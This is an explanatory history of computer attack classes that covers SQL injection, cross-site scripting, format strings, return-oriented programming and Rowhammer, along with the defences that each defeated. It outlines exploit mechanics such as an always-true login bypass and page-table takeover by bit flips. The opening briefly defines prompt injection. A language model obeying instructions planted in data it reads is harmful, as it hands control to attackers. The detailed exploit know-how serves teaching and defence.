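# Newly discovered attack classes that overturned earlier security assurances

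## What is an attack class, and how was injection recognised as one?

In computer security, an attack class is a family of attacks that share one mechanism and break the same assumption. Assessors judge a system's security against the attacks they can think of. Several times, researchers have later described a class that assessors had not considered, and systems with good security records turned out to be vulnerable to it. Examples include attacks on web forms, attacks on memory chips, and prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions that someone has placed in the data it reads.

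A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its security rules forbid, and an exploit is a worked-out way of using a vulnerability. An instance of a class is a particular vulnerability or attack that belongs to it. The difference between instance and class is clearest in the repair, because a vendor can patch an instance, while a new class obliges everyone who relied on the broken assumption to check their own systems again. Most classes also have an enabling feature, which is a design choice that the attack depends on and that was usually made because it was useful.

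Assurance means grounds for believing a system secure. There are four main kinds:

- **Testing** runs the system on chosen inputs and compares the results with what the tester expects. It covers those inputs, and only the failures that the tester would recognise as failures.
- **Expert review** has a person read the design or the code. Reviewers look for patterns they know to be dangerous.
- **A deployed defence**, such as a filter that removes certain characters, blocks a route that its designer expected attackers to take.
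- **Proof** derives from definitions that a certain kind of behaviour cannot occur. It can cover infinitely many inputs, which no test can, but it applies to the system and the attack as the definitions describe them.

All four depend on a threat model, the list of what the assessors assume an attacker can do and wants to do, though in practice nobody may have written it down. Injection, one of the oldest attack classes on the web, is a good example of how much depends on these assumptions, because a login form is enough to show how it works.

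### How a password becomes a command

Most websites keep their records in a database and query it in SQL (Structured Query Language). Su and Wassermann, in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006), take as their example a login page whose program builds its query by joining fixed pieces of text to whatever the visitor has typed:

```
SELECT * FROM accounts
WHERE name='[typed name]' AND password='[typed password]'
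```

The programmer supplies the quote marks, which show the database where each piece of data begins and ends. When a visitor types an ordinary name and password, the database receives the finished line, splits it into words and symbols, and works out its grammar, which is a SELECT command with a two-part condition. Each part compares a column with a piece of quoted text. If an account matches, the site lets the visitor in.

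Suppose instead that the typed password begins with a quote mark. The site's program copies that character into the line like any other. To the database, though, it closes the string that the programmer had opened. The password now reads as empty, and whatever the visitor typed next stands outside the quotes, where the grammar expects SQL. In the example the text goes on with the word OR and a comparison that is always true. SQL groups AND before OR, so the condition amounts to:

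(the name matches AND the password is empty) OR (something true)

Every row in the table satisfies this condition, so the database returns accounts. The site treats a non-empty result as a successful login and lets the visitor in without a password.

No component has malfunctioned here. The database ran a grammatical command, and the web program joined strings as its code directs. Su and Wassermann attribute the fault to a difference in how the two treat the query. The database interprets it as a structured command, while the web program handles it as a plain string of characters, and nothing in the finished query records which characters came from the visitor. A tester who tries a right password, a wrong one and a blank one will see correct behaviour each time. The attack is possible because programmers build commands by joining text, a habit they adopted because it is easy and nearly always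 works.

### Forristal's article in *Phrack*

The first public account of SQL injection is probably *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, which Jeff Forristal published under the pseudonym rain.forest.puppy in issue 54 of the hacker magazine *Phrack* on 25 December 1998. Motherboard's *The History of SQL Injection, the Hack That Will Never Go Away* (2015) credits him as "possibly" the first to document it.

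Forristal was writing about how to hack a Windows NT server, rather than looking for a new kind of attack, when he came across something out of the ordinary, according to Kerner's 2013 interview piece *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* The *Phrack* article therefore covers common NT web software: Microsoft's web server IIS, the FrontPage extensions, the insecure sample pages shipped with various products, and the Cold Fusion scripting system. The database flaw comes last, under a heading that names ODBC (an interface between programs and databases) and Microsoft SQL Server 6.5.

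Forristal's explanation covered only some injection attacks. He attributed the problem to SQL Server's acceptance of batch commands (several commands in one line), which let a visitor "piggyback" a command onto the site's own. But the login attack described above contains no second command, so a database that refused batches would still run it. Forristal had tested only SQL Server and asked readers whether Oracle and Informix databases were vulnerable too, though one of his closing lessons, not to assume that user input is safe in SQL queries, applied to every database.

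A colleague of Forristal's had reported the matter to Microsoft. By Forristal's account, the company answered that it was not a problem and that nobody needed to do anything to stop it, a reply he called "hilarious". He did not give Microsoft's reasons. The reply may have been correct about the product, because SQL Server executed the text it received, as designed. A reviewer who checked only whether the database met its specification would have found nothing to fix, because the mistake was in how other people's programs composed the text they sent to it.

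The article also shows a deployed defence failing. In IIS, query files with the extension .idc doubled every quote mark in a visitor's text. SQL reads two consecutive quote marks inside a string as one literal quote mark, so the text stayed inside its string and the attack on quoted fields failed. But numbers in SQL take no quote marks. Where a query compared a column with a number, such as a telephone number, the visitor could type digits followed by SQL. This attack needed no quote marks, so doubling them did not stop it.

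Seven years later, Su and Wassermann illustrated the same gap with an example online shop page that doubles the quote marks in both of its fields, one of which holds a numeric card type. Adding an always-true OR condition after the number makes the page list every card number in the database. Forbidding quote marks altogether doesn't stop this attack either, and it also rejects customer names such as O'Brian.

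Forristal's next publication on the subject, *NT ODBC Remote Compromise* (Astley and Rain Forest Puppy, 1999), again read as a report on particular products. It described how Microsoft's Jet database engine let people embed program code in text expressions. Because IIS ran database commands with the operating system's own privileges, a remote attacker could gain full control of the server.

### Two more attacks with the same structure

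On 2 February 2000, Microsoft and CERT, the computer emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published coordinated warnings about web pages. Microsoft's *Cross-Site Scripting Security Exposure Executive Summary* (2000) announced "a new class of security attack" and stressed that it affected every web server and browser on the market.

Web pages can contain scripts, which are small programs that the visitor's browser runs. Special characters such as angle brackets separate script from ordinary text. Many sites also repeat a visitor's input, as when a search page prints the search term above the results. In cross-site scripting, an attacker prepares a link to a legitimate site with a script in place of the search term. When the victim follows the link, the site copies the script into its page, and the browser runs it as if it were the site's own. The script can then send the attacker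 the page's contents or the visitor's cookie, a small file the site uses to recognise returning visitors.

CERT's *Malicious HTML Tags Embedded in Client Web Requests* (2000) explains how careful developers had missed this. Discussion boards had long filtered out scripts that one user might post for another to read, but many sites overlooked scripts that a visitor sends and only that visitor receives back. The advisory puts the developers' reasoning as a question: "why would a user enter malicious code that only the user will see?" Their threat model included hostile users but not honest users who unknowingly send a malicious script by following a link someone else wrote. SSL, the protocol that protected web traffic, encrypted the script along with everything else and gave no warning, since the visitor was connected to the genuine site.

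The attack was older than its name. Robertson (2005), in *myspace hack*, a message to a security mailing list, recalled script injection on web forums as a problem from about 1996 that had no name that he knew of. According to Microsoft's *Happy 10th birthday Cross-Site Scripting!* (2009), a small group of Microsoft engineers drew up six candidate names in January 2000 and chose "Cross Site Scripting" the next day. The name at first covered only the variant in which a site echoes a link's contents straight back, and was later widened to include the stored variant that Robertson remembered. Outsiders were slower to recognise a class. Two days after the warnings, Hollebeek (2000), in *recent 'cross site scripting' CERT advisory*, listed misconceptions in press reports, the first being that this was a single bug.

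Format-string attacks came to attention in the same year, in a different part of computing. Programs in the language C print text through functions such as `printf`, which take a template, called a format string, that mixes plain text with directives beginning with a percent sign. Most directives make the function fetch the next value from memory and print it in a given style, but one writes the number of characters printed so far into memory. The programmer can safely print a user's text by writing the template and passing the text in as a value. A common shortcut is to pass the user's text as the template itself. The output is the same for ordinary text, but if the text contains directives, the function carries them out, fetching values that the program never supplied and so exposing its memory. An attacker can also use the writing directive to change that memory and take over the program.

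The hacker scut (2001), in *Exploiting Format String Vulnerabilities*, called this "a whole new class of vulnerabilities" and dated public knowledge of it to June 1999 but recognition of the danger to June 2000. The affected programs were years old, more than six years in the case of the file server wu-ftpd and more than eight for the remote-login program on the IRIX operating system. Yet the pattern is easy to spot in source code, and scut noted that automated tools could find the simple cases reliably. So the reviewers of those programs mainly lacked a reason to look, rather than skill or care, because programmers regarded a missing template as untidy code. The tools also missed the flaw where a program wrapped `printf` in its own function, until someone specified that the wrapper behaved like a format function.

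These cases were linked by the observation that each mixed data and control information in one channel. scut traced format-string attacks to a "channeling problem", which can arise when a system merges a data channel and a control channel into one and uses special characters to mark which is active. His examples included older telephone networks, where control tones shared the line with the caller's voice and a caller who could produce the tones could seize the line. He did not list databases, but they fit his description. *Injection problem*, from the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), states that all injection flaws let control information into a channel meant for user data, and gives SQL injection and format strings as the classic examples.

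| Attack | Text the program builds | What interprets it | What turns data into control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | a database query | the database | a quote mark, or any SQL after a number |
| Cross-site scripting | a web page | the visitor's browser | angle brackets |
| Format string | a print template | the C printing function | a percent sign |

Seen this way, every row involves the same broken assumption, that text from a user will remain data when another program reads it. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a copy of the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, similarly describes the cause as a failure to verify assumptions about what counts as data and what counts as control. The grouping also mattered in practice. Sekar's *An Efficient Black-box Technique for Defeating Web Application Attacks* found that injection flaws dominated public vulnerability reports from 2006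 and 2007, as buffer overflows (writes past the end of a memory area) had in earlier years.

### A formal definition, and what its proof covered

Until 2006, injection attacks resembled one another but had no exact definition. That year Su and Wassermann gave what they believed to be the first formal one. It uses the parse tree, a diagram of a command's grammar in which each branching point, or node, stands for a grammatical unit such as a number, a comparison or a whole condition. In the harmless login, a single node has exactly the characters of the typed password beneath it. In the attack, the typed text covers the end of one string, the word OR and part of a new comparison. No single node has exactly that text beneath it, so the visitor's input has changed the command's syntactic structure.

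Put more exactly, let a web application *P* turn inputs *i*₁, …, *i*ₙ into a query *q* by joining constant strings to filtered inputs *f*(*i*), and let *U* be the set of grammatical units that the programmer allows a user to supply. Then *q* is an injection attack if two conditions hold:

1. *q* is a grammatical query, with a valid parse tree.
2. At least one filtered input in *q* is not the complete text of a unit in *U*, as that tree divides the query.

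The first condition excludes garbled text that the database would reject anyway. The definition is not specific to SQL, and the two authors applied it to cross-site scripting, operating-system command lines and XPath, a query language for XML documents.

Su and Wassermann also built a defence, SQLCHECK, on their definition of an attack. The program puts a marker on each side of every user input and keeps the markers in place as the input becomes part of a query. It then parses the query with a modified grammar in which a pair of markers may enclose only a complete permitted unit. If the parse succeeds, SQLCHECK strips the markers and passes the query on; otherwise it blocks it. Su and Wassermann proved that this procedure lets a query through if and only if it is grammatical and not an attack under their definition. In tests on five web applications, each written in two programming languages,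 SQLCHECK stopped all 18,424 attacks per language and allowed all 3,824 legitimate requests, adding about three milliseconds per query.

Few systems of the time had assurance like that, and the paper described its limits. The attack strings came from another research group, which had compiled them from published advisories, so nobody had written them to defeat SQLCHECK in particular. The proof treated the markers as symbols that no user could type, but the program used random four-letter strings, which an attacker could discover by trying them all. The paper included a repair for this. The definition also assumed that the programmer's own part of each query was correct.

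Six years later, Ray and Ligatti raised a deeper objection in *Defining Code-injection Attacks* (2012), arguing that changing the syntactic structure is the wrong test. If a query compares a PIN with whatever the visitor types, a visitor can type a call to one of the database's functions. The call is a complete grammatical unit with its own node in the parse tree, so SQLCHECK can let it pass, and the database runs the function. The test can also report an attack when no one has injected any code. If a site joins a typed file name and a typed extension inside one quoted string, SQLCHECK reports an attack because neither input fills the string on its own.

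Su and Wassermann's scheme lets an engineer remove function calls from the permitted set *U*. Ray and Ligatti replied that it is unclear how an engineer would know exactly which units to remove, and that the same unit may be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. That seems right, and it means the scheme still depends on someone foreseeing the attacks. The 2006 theorem remained true, but its definition of "attack" turned out not to match the ordinary meaning of the word.

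Under Ray and Ligatti's own definition, an injected symbol counts as code unless it is inside a finished value, such as a number or a quoted string, that the database does not need to process further. They used this definition to prove, for a simplified version of SQL, that every application that always copies some untrusted input unchanged into its query is open to injection. Buro and Mastroeni observe in *Abstract Code Injection* that many researchers have studied how to prevent injection, but only a few have taken on the harder problem of defining it.

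### Parameterised queries and the persistence of injection

The standard remedy is the parameterised query, or prepared statement, in which the programmer writes the command with placeholders for the user's values. The database parses this template first, which fixes the command's structure. It receives the values separately and treats them only as data. A password containing a quote mark and the word OR is then checked like any other password and matches no account. MITRE, which maintains the weakness catalogue, recommends mechanisms of this sort because they enforce the separation between data and code automatically. In principle, this removes the flaw for every value passed this way, including attack strings that nobody has thought of yet, so programmers do not have to judge which inputs look dangerous.

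A remedy has been public since the flaw was first described in 1998, when Forristal wrote that the best protection was for sites to call procedures stored in the database and pass the user's text to them as parameters. Injection is still common, partly because a parameter can stand only for a value, and some applications need users to supply other parts of a command. Bugzilla, a bug-tracking system, lets people save whole search conditions for later use, and Su and Wassermann point out that techniques which confine input to values cannot serve such programs. Saved text also allows second-order attacks, in which a program stores hostile input safely and later joins it into a new query. Database libraries that build queries for the programmer can also contain the flaw. The teaching page *SQL Injection* cites a 2008 case in the widely used web framework Ruby on Rails, in the settings for how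 many results a query returns and where they start.

Injection flaws persist mostly because of how programmers ordinarily work. In 2015, after a breach at the British telecoms company TalkTalk exposed the details of at least 150,000 people, Motherboard interviewed people who disagreed about the cause. Mustafa Al-Bassam, a security researcher and former hacker, blamed a shortage of trained programmers and managers who press for working software over secure software. Troy Hunt, who runs a site that tracks data breaches, rejected pressure as an excuse and pointed to online tutorials that still taught the unsafe method. Both explanations depend on the fact that a page that joins strings gives the right answer to every ordinary user, so its author sees no reason to change it and routine tests don't reveal the flaw.

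CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a vulnerability database run from Luxembourg, listed 27,742 records under SQL injection in August 2026. In one record, from November 2025, the control page for a line of FM radio transmitters inserted two values from the user directly into a database command.

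## Why did non-executable memory not stop attackers from running code?

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data. In the early 2000s, the makers of several operating systems tried a similar separation in memory, where a program's instructions and data are both stored as bytes. They made the parts of memory that hold data non-executable, so the processor would not run anything stored there. This was meant to stop attackers from using buffer overflows to run their own code.

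### How an overflow takes over a program

A program consists of functions, which are blocks of code that call one another. Each call stores a return address, the place where the processor should continue once the function finishes, in a region of memory called the stack. The stack also holds the function's local variables. The function ends with a return instruction, which takes the address off the stack and sends the processor there.

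Suppose a function reserves 64 bytes for a name and copies in whatever text arrives. C does not check the length, so a longer name runs into the neighbouring memory and can overwrite the return address. An accidental overflow usually just crashes the program, because the new address points to nothing useful. In the classic attack, however, the attacker puts machine code in the "name" and overwrites the return address with the name's location. When the function returns, the processor runs the attacker's code with all the program's privileges.

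*Modern Exploitation Techniques and Defenses*, by Davi, Liebchen and Sadeghi, traces this kind of code injection to the Morris worm of 1988. Aleph One's *Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit* explained it to hackers step by step in *Phrack* in 1996.

Shacham (2007) points out in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* that an attacker must first divert the program from its normal course and then make it do something useful to the attacker. Some defences make the first step harder. For instance, a compiler can place a random value next to the return address and have the function check that value before it returns. Non-executable memory is meant to block the second step.

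### Separating writable memory from executable memory

In April 1997 the programmer Alexander Peslyak, known as Solar Designer, posted a patch for Linux that made the stack non-executable. Injected code usually sat on the stack, so existing exploits stopped working. The patch left other data areas executable, partly because the x86 processors in most personal computers had no setting that made a page of memory readable but not executable.

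W⊕X (pronounced "W xor X") extends the idea to all of a program's memory. Any part may be writable or executable, but never both. The PaX project released non-executable pages for Linux on x86 in 2000, working around the missing processor setting. Its design notes describe a further restriction that stops a program from making writable memory executable later. OpenBSD adopted W⊕X in May 2003 for four processor families that supported it directly, and extended it to x86 that November. Miller (2003) wrote in the release announcement, *OpenBSD 3.3 released*, that an attacker was now "unable to write code anywhere in memory where it can be executed".

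Microsoft followed in August 2004 with Windows XP Service Pack 2, which used a new execute-permission bit in AMD and Intel processors. By default, its version, Data Execution Prevention, covered only Windows' own system programs and programs that opted in, according to *Part 3: Memory Protection Technologies* (Andersen and Abella, 2004). Windows also still let programs request memory that was both writable and executable, because some programs generate code as they run.

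Miller's claim was accurate for programs that followed the rule. But an attacker doesn't have to write any code if the program already contains enough to use.

### Return-into-libc

Nearly every Unix program loads the standard C library, libc, which includes a function that runs any command passed to it. An attacker can overwrite the return address with the location of this function and place the address of a command on the stack, where the function reads its argument. When the vulnerable function returns, the processor executes the library function, which runs the attacker's command. The processor never tries to execute the data the attacker wrote, so W⊕X does not block the attack.

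Solar Designer knew about this attack, called return-into-libc. In June 1997, in *Non-executable stack patch*, he called his own patch "by no means a complete solution". Two months later, in *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)*, Solar Designer (1997) published working exploits against it and a partial fix, which moved the libraries to addresses that contained a zero byte. C treats a zero byte as the end of a string, so an overflowing copy would stop there, before it could write the command that the function needed.

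In January 1998, less than six months after the repair, Rafal Wojtczuk bypassed it by showing that an attacker could reach library functions through a table inside the vulnerable program, at addresses the repair had not changed. *Defeating Solaris/SPARC Non-Executable Stack Protection* (McDonald, 1999) then adapted the method to a different operating system and processor.

When OpenBSD and Microsoft deployed W⊕X, defenders had already known for years that attackers could reuse existing code. Shacham gives two reasons why they still thought W⊕X worthwhile. A return-into-libc attack could only call one function after another, whereas injected code can branch. It also depended on particular functions, and the maintainers of libc could perhaps remove the dangerous ones. On this view, W⊕X left attackers able to run only a short list of existing functions instead of any program they chose.

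### Return-oriented programming

Shacham showed in 2007 that both supposed limits were false. His attack uses sequences of two or three instructions, each ending in a return instruction, instead of calling whole functions. Many of these are instructions that no programmer or compiler put there.

Such sequences exist because x86 instructions vary in length and can start at any byte. Shacham compares x86 code to English printed without spaces, where a reader who starts in the wrong place will find other words. His example is a run of ten bytes from a libc function, which the compiler produced as two instructions. If the processor starts one byte later, it finds four:

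| Starting point | Bytes | What the processor does |
|---|---|---|
| As compiled | f7 c7 07 00 00 00 | tests three bits of a register |
| | 0f 95 45 c3 | sets a byte in memory according to the result |
| One byte later | c7 07 00 00 00 0f | writes a fixed number into memory |
| | 95 | swaps the contents of two registers |
| | 45 | adds 1 to a register |
| | c3 | returns |

A register is a small storage location inside the processor. In the compiled code, the final byte, c3, is part of the offset −61, but on its own it is the return instruction.

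Shacham wrote a program to collect these sequences. It finds every c3 byte in the library and works backwards, checking whether the preceding one or more bytes form a valid instruction and repeating the check from each instruction it finds. It searched about 1.2 million bytes of libc in 1.6 seconds and found thousands of usable sequences. In the part of the library that Shacham analysed more closely, c3 occurred 5,483 times, and more than a third of these occurrences were not intended as return instructions.

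The attacker strings the sequences together by writing a list of their addresses on the stack. Each return instruction takes the next address from the list and sends the processor to it. The list can also contain numbers. One common sequence moves the next item on the stack into a register and then returns, so an attacker who wants the number 5 in that register writes the address of the sequence followed by 5. Shacham calls an arrangement like this, which performs one specific operation, a gadget. He built gadgets that read and write memory, do arithmetic and logic, jump, and make requests to the operating system.

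Jumps remove the straight-line limit. An ordinary program keeps its place with the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction. In this attack the stack pointer does that job, because it marks the next item in the list, so changing the stack pointer amounts to a jump. For a conditional jump, let *c* be 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, and let *d* be the distance to skip. The gadgets compute:

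new stack pointer = old stack pointer + (*d* AND −*c*)

In the processor's 32-bit arithmetic, −1 is 32 ones, so the AND leaves *d* unchanged and the attack skips ahead. If *c* is 0, the AND gives 0 and the attack continues with the next gadget. With conditional jumps and memory, the gadgets are Turing-complete, meaning they can express any computation a computer can perform. Removing functions from libc does not stop the attack, because it doesn't need to call any.

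Shacham named the technique return-oriented programming. He demonstrated it only on a small program he had written to be vulnerable, using one version of libc to open a command shell. He conjectured that any sufficiently large body of x86 code would contain enough sequences for the technique to work. It also turned out to work beyond x86. In a later paper, *Return-Oriented Programming*, Roemer, Buchanan, Shacham and colleagues built a full set of gadgets on SPARC processors. SPARC instructions all have the same length and fixed starting points, so the code contains no hidden instructions, but the ones the compiler had intended were enough.

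### How much of this was new?

Newsham (1997) described the central idea in *Re: Smashing the Stack: prevention?*, weeks after the first patch and ten years before Shacham's paper. Most programs contain code that loads registers from the stack and then returns. Newsham pointed out that an attacker could chain such pieces to make any request to the operating system, and called the rest "just a simple matter of coding". He did not publish an exploit or suggest that the pieces could express loops and decisions.

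Krahmer (2005), in *x86-64 buffer overflow exploits and the borrowed code chunks exploitation technique*, came closer to Shacham's result. On the new 64-bit version of x86, functions take their arguments from registers rather than the stack, so the usual return-into-libc attack failed. Krahmer linked short pieces of existing code through their return instructions to load the right registers, and then called a library function. His method could not branch or loop, and it still needed that function. Shacham proved by construction that an attacker could overcome both limits.

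Roemer and colleagues acknowledged that full return-oriented programming made little practical difference on most computers. An attacker could already use a short return-into-libc attack to ask the operating system to make some memory executable, and then run injected code as before. PaX refused such requests, which broke programs that generate code, but most systems granted them. Full return-oriented programming had practical value only where an attacker could not change the permissions, as on the iPhone and one model of voting machine. Elsewhere, it mattered because it refuted what Roemer and colleagues call a pervasive assumption, that keeping out malicious code is enough to keep out malicious computation. Researchers later generalised this into a theory of the unintended computation that programs make possible.

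### Randomised addresses, control-flow integrity and shadow stacks

All these attacks require the attacker to know where things are in memory. Address-space layout randomisation, another PaX feature that later became widespread, loads the stack and the libraries at unpredictable addresses each time a program starts. A wrong guess will probably crash the program, and an administrator can notice repeated crashes. But if another flaw in the program reveals its memory contents, the attacker does not need to guess, and the overview of PaX acknowledged that code reuse would then work with complete reliability. The deployed versions of randomisation also moved each library as a single block, so one leaked address could reveal the location of every instruction sequence in that library.

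Other defenders looked for signs of return-oriented programming, such as its unusual use of return instructions. By 2010 researchers had developed a variant that used no return instructions. The defences had addressed only one form of the attack, not its underlying mechanism.

Control-flow integrity is more general. It determines in advance where each jump, call and return in a program may go, and adds checks that stop the program if the destination is anywhere else. The PaX team sketched a version for returns in 2003, in which the compiler puts a label after each call and the function checks for that label before returning. A research group that included Ligatti published the first practical scheme in 2005. Roemer and colleagues recommended this approach because, unlike W⊕X, it came with a proof.

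Control-flow integrity took another decade or more to deploy. According to isopenbsdsecu.re's *Control-flow integrity*, Windows had a form of it by 2015, Android used it for some applications from 2017, and Apple introduced a related protection, pointer authentication, in its 2018 phone processor. Pointer authentication stores a short cryptographic check in the unused top bits of an address so a program can detect a forged address before using it.

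A shadow stack protects return addresses more simply, by keeping a second copy of each in memory that ordinary instructions cannot write to. In Intel's hardware version, part of its Control-flow Enforcement Technology, the processor compares the two copies at every return and raises an error if they differ. A return-oriented attack then fails at its first forged address. But programs also jump to addresses stored elsewhere, which need separate checks. According to a Phrack article on bypassing the Intel protections and their Arm equivalents, Linux programs do not yet commonly verify every such address.

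### Attacks that change only data

Even perfect control-flow integrity would not stop an attack that changes only a program's data. For example, a server might record in a variable whether the current user is an administrator. An attacker who uses an overflow to change that variable gains an administrator's powers, even though every function still returns to the right place. Newsham had mentioned this possibility in 1997 too.

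In its 2003 planning notes, the PaX team called attacks of this kind "probably the hardest problem of all". A defence would have to recognise that a value was wrong even though the program was using it normally. The team suspected that detecting this in general was equivalent to the halting problem, deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no program can solve for all cases. The alternative is to prevent the overflow, for example by writing software in languages that check the length of every copy.

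### Was the defence worth deploying?

Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, rejected the original non-executable stack patch. In August 1998, he argued that attackers would take the patch into account if it became the default. Lichtenwalder (1998), who quotes this argument in a reply on the kernel mailing list, wanted the patch anyway because people still tried exploits that were years old and he preferred a line in a log file to a break-in.

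Torvalds was right about what capable attackers would do, but that doesn't show the patch was useless, because he didn't account for the difficulty of adapting to it. In *Re: Buffer overflow prevention* (2003), Solar Designer said it was wrong to claim that a non-executable stack gave no protection, and worse to claim that it made these attacks impossible. It fixed no vulnerabilities, he wrote, but it made some harder to exploit and did not slow the computer down. A remote attacker had to know the target's exact version of libc, and a wrong guess could crash the program and alert its owner.

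Some of that difficulty was temporary, because once someone has written a tool to build chains of gadgets, later attackers have much less work to do. Roemer and colleagues wrote a compiler that turned programs in a general-purpose language into such chains, and by 2011 commercial security tools supported the technique.

The more lasting benefit came from combining defences. The PaX team had warned against judging each defence alone, because blocking either injected code or the reuse of existing code looks pointless if attackers can still do the other. Control-flow integrity, for example, depends on W⊕X because its checks are themselves instructions in memory. Without W⊕X, an attacker could overwrite the checks or run new code that had none.

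## How did a memory reliability fault become an attack?

Non-executable memory and control-flow integrity both depend on memory keeping the values that programs write to it. Engineers have always known that a stored bit occasionally flips, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, without any program writing to it. Computer makers treated these bit flips as accidents and tried to keep them rare. But an attacker who could cause them on purpose would not need a flaw in any program.

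### How one wrong signature reveals an RSA key

Cryptographers worked out how attackers could exploit deliberate hardware faults long before anyone showed how to cause them with an ordinary program. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (1997), in *On the Importance of Checking Cryptographic Protocols for Faults*, described how to recover secret keys from the wrong answers a faulty device gives. Their best-known attack is on RSA, a widely used system for encryption and digital signatures.

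The owner of an RSA key chooses two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *N* along with a number *e*. The owner also uses *p* and *q* to calculate a private number *d*. To sign a message, represented as a number *m*, the owner computes *s* = *m*ᵈ mod *N*, where "mod *N*" means the remainder after division by *N*. Anyone can check the signature by confirming that *s*ᵉ mod *N* equals *m*. Boneh and colleagues note that direct attacks on RSA seem to require factoring *N*, and RSA's security relies on factoring being impractical when the primes are large.

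Many devices save time by calculating the signature modulo *p* and modulo *q* separately. They then combine the two results using the Chinese remainder theorem, which guarantees that exactly one number below *N* has a given pair of remainders. Boneh and colleagues showed that a single wrong signature is enough to break such a device. For example, let *p* = 11, *q* = 13, *N* = 143 and *e* = 7, and let the message be 5.

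1. The device finds that the signature should leave remainder 4 when divided by 11 and remainder 8 when divided by 13. The only number below 143 that does both is 125, the correct signature.
2. Suppose a fault changes the 8 to a 9, which in binary is a change of one bit (1000 to 1001). The number with remainders 4 and 9 is 48, so the device outputs 48.
3. The attacker raises 48 to the public power 7 and subtracts the message. The result is a multiple of 11, because that half of the calculation was correct, but not of 13, because the other half was wrong.
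4. The greatest common divisor of this result and *N* is therefore *p*: gcd(48⁷ − 5, 143) = 11.

Dividing 143 by 11 gives 13, so the attacker has both primes and can calculate the private number. Computers can find the greatest common divisor of very large numbers quickly, so the attack works just as well on a full-sized key. The attack breaks the assumption that the device calculates correctly, but doesn't contradict what mathematicians believed about factoring. The device can protect itself by checking each signature with the public number *e* before releasing it.

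Other schemes took more faults to break. Boneh and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need about 10 faulty runs of the Fiat–Shamir identification protocol and about 10,000 of Schnorr's.

In 2014, researchers reported that an ordinary program could cause faults in a computer's memory chips. Fault attacks had seemed to have limited reach, because someone had to cause the fault. According to *Bug Attacks* (2008), the original attacks required the attacker to have the device in hand and disturb it at a particular moment. Some experts also thought that modern hardware made such faults unlikely. In *Vulnerability of RSA vs. DLP to single-bit faults*, a message sent to a cryptography mailing list later in 2014, on 1 November, Gutmann called the 1997 fault model "rather abstract". He was thinking of errors in a processor's registers, and pointed out that many processors had error correction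 on their internal storage and memory buses.

### Why reading one row of memory disturbs the next

The main memory of most computers is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which stores each bit as electric charge in a cell with a tiny capacitor. The cells form a grid, and each row shares a control wire called a wordline. To read even one byte, the chip must open the whole row by raising the voltage on its wordline. The charge in every cell then flows into a row buffer, which reads the values and restores the charge. Each block of rows, called a bank, has one buffer, so the chip must close one row before it can open another in the same bank.

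The charge also leaks away by itself, so the memory refreshes every row on a schedule, at least once every 64 milliseconds in the DDR3 generation common in the early 2010s.

Opening and closing a row many times in quick succession makes some cells in nearby rows leak charge faster. If a cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, its bit flips, an effect now called Rowhammer. Kim, Daly and colleagues, in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), suggested several physical causes, including that a voltage change on one wordline may partly switch on the transistors of the next row. They found that 139,000 openings could be enough to flip a bit. Since opening and closing a row takes about 50 nanoseconds, there is time for more than a million openings between refreshes.

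Ordinary programs rarely open the same DRAM row many times in quick succession, because the processor reads recently used data from its cache instead. Kim and colleagues wrote a short program that alternately read two addresses in different rows of the same bank, clearing both from the cache each time. It needed no special privileges. On one Intel system, it flipped more than 11,000 bits of a 2-gigabyte module in each of two runs, although it wrote nothing to memory during the repeated reads. A control program that read only one address flipped none, because the row stayed open and every read came from the row buffer.

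Researchers tested 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers on custom equipment and found errors in 110 of them, including every tested module made in 2012 or 2013. The errors occurred because manufacturers had made memory cheaper by shrinking the cells and packing them closer together.

### What the manufacturers already knew

DRAM makers had known since the first commercial DRAM chip, the Intel 1103, that cells could disturb one another. According to Kim and colleagues, manufacturers dealt with the problem by improving isolation between cells and screening finished chips for errors. The industry knew about this form of disturbance by 2012 at the latest, when Intel filed several patent applications on what it called "row hammer". The earliest of these became public while the 2014 paper was under review.

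It is less certain how the manufacturers classed the problem. Seaborn and Dullien, who published their own attack on the blog of Google's Project Zero security team in 2015, suggested that vendors might have considered it only a reliability issue. They had some evidence for this inference. The new LPDDR4 memory standard already included countermeasures, yet of the public material they had seen on the effect, only the 2014 paper discussed security.

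The classification changes what a test should look for. A reliability engineer wants to know how often normal use will cause an error, and normal programs hardly ever open the same rows hundreds of thousands of times in a few milliseconds, but an attacker can do so deliberately. There had also been warnings that memory errors could be a security problem. Seaborn and Dullien cite a 2003 paper by Govindavajhala and Appel, which showed how a program could use random bit flips to escape from a Java virtual machine, the software that is supposed to confine it.

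### From a flipped bit to control of the machine

Kim and colleagues believed that someone could develop their program into an attack that took over a computer, but left this for future research. Seaborn and Dullien built such an attack the following year. Their main target was the page table, the operating system's record of which physical pages of memory each program may use. The processor uses this record to find a program's data, so the separation between programs depends on it.

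The attack runs as an ordinary Linux program and has four main steps:

1. The program hammers its own memory until it finds a cell that flips. Flips tend to be repeatable, so the same cell will probably flip again.
2. It gives the page containing that cell back to the operating system, then asks for the same file to be mapped into its memory again and again. Each mapping needs page tables, which soon fill most of the physical memory, probably including the page with the weak cell.
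3. It hammers the neighbouring rows again. The flip changes a page number in one of its page tables, so the entry now points to a different physical page. Because page tables fill most of the memory, this page is likely to be another of the program's own page tables.
4. The program can now edit its own page table and give itself access to any page in the machine.

From there, the two researchers overwrote part of a program that runs with administrator privileges and used it to run their own code.

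Their other exploit defeated a different kind of assurance. Native Client, a Google system for running untrusted machine code, checked every program before it ran and rejected any that could make an unsafe jump. The exploit filled memory with code that had passed this check and then flipped bits in it, so the check's result no longer applied. About 13% of the possible flips in the targeted instruction sequence were useful. A useful flip let the program jump into the middle of an instruction, where the processor would read the bytes as different instructions. Shacham had used the same property of x86 code for return-oriented programming.

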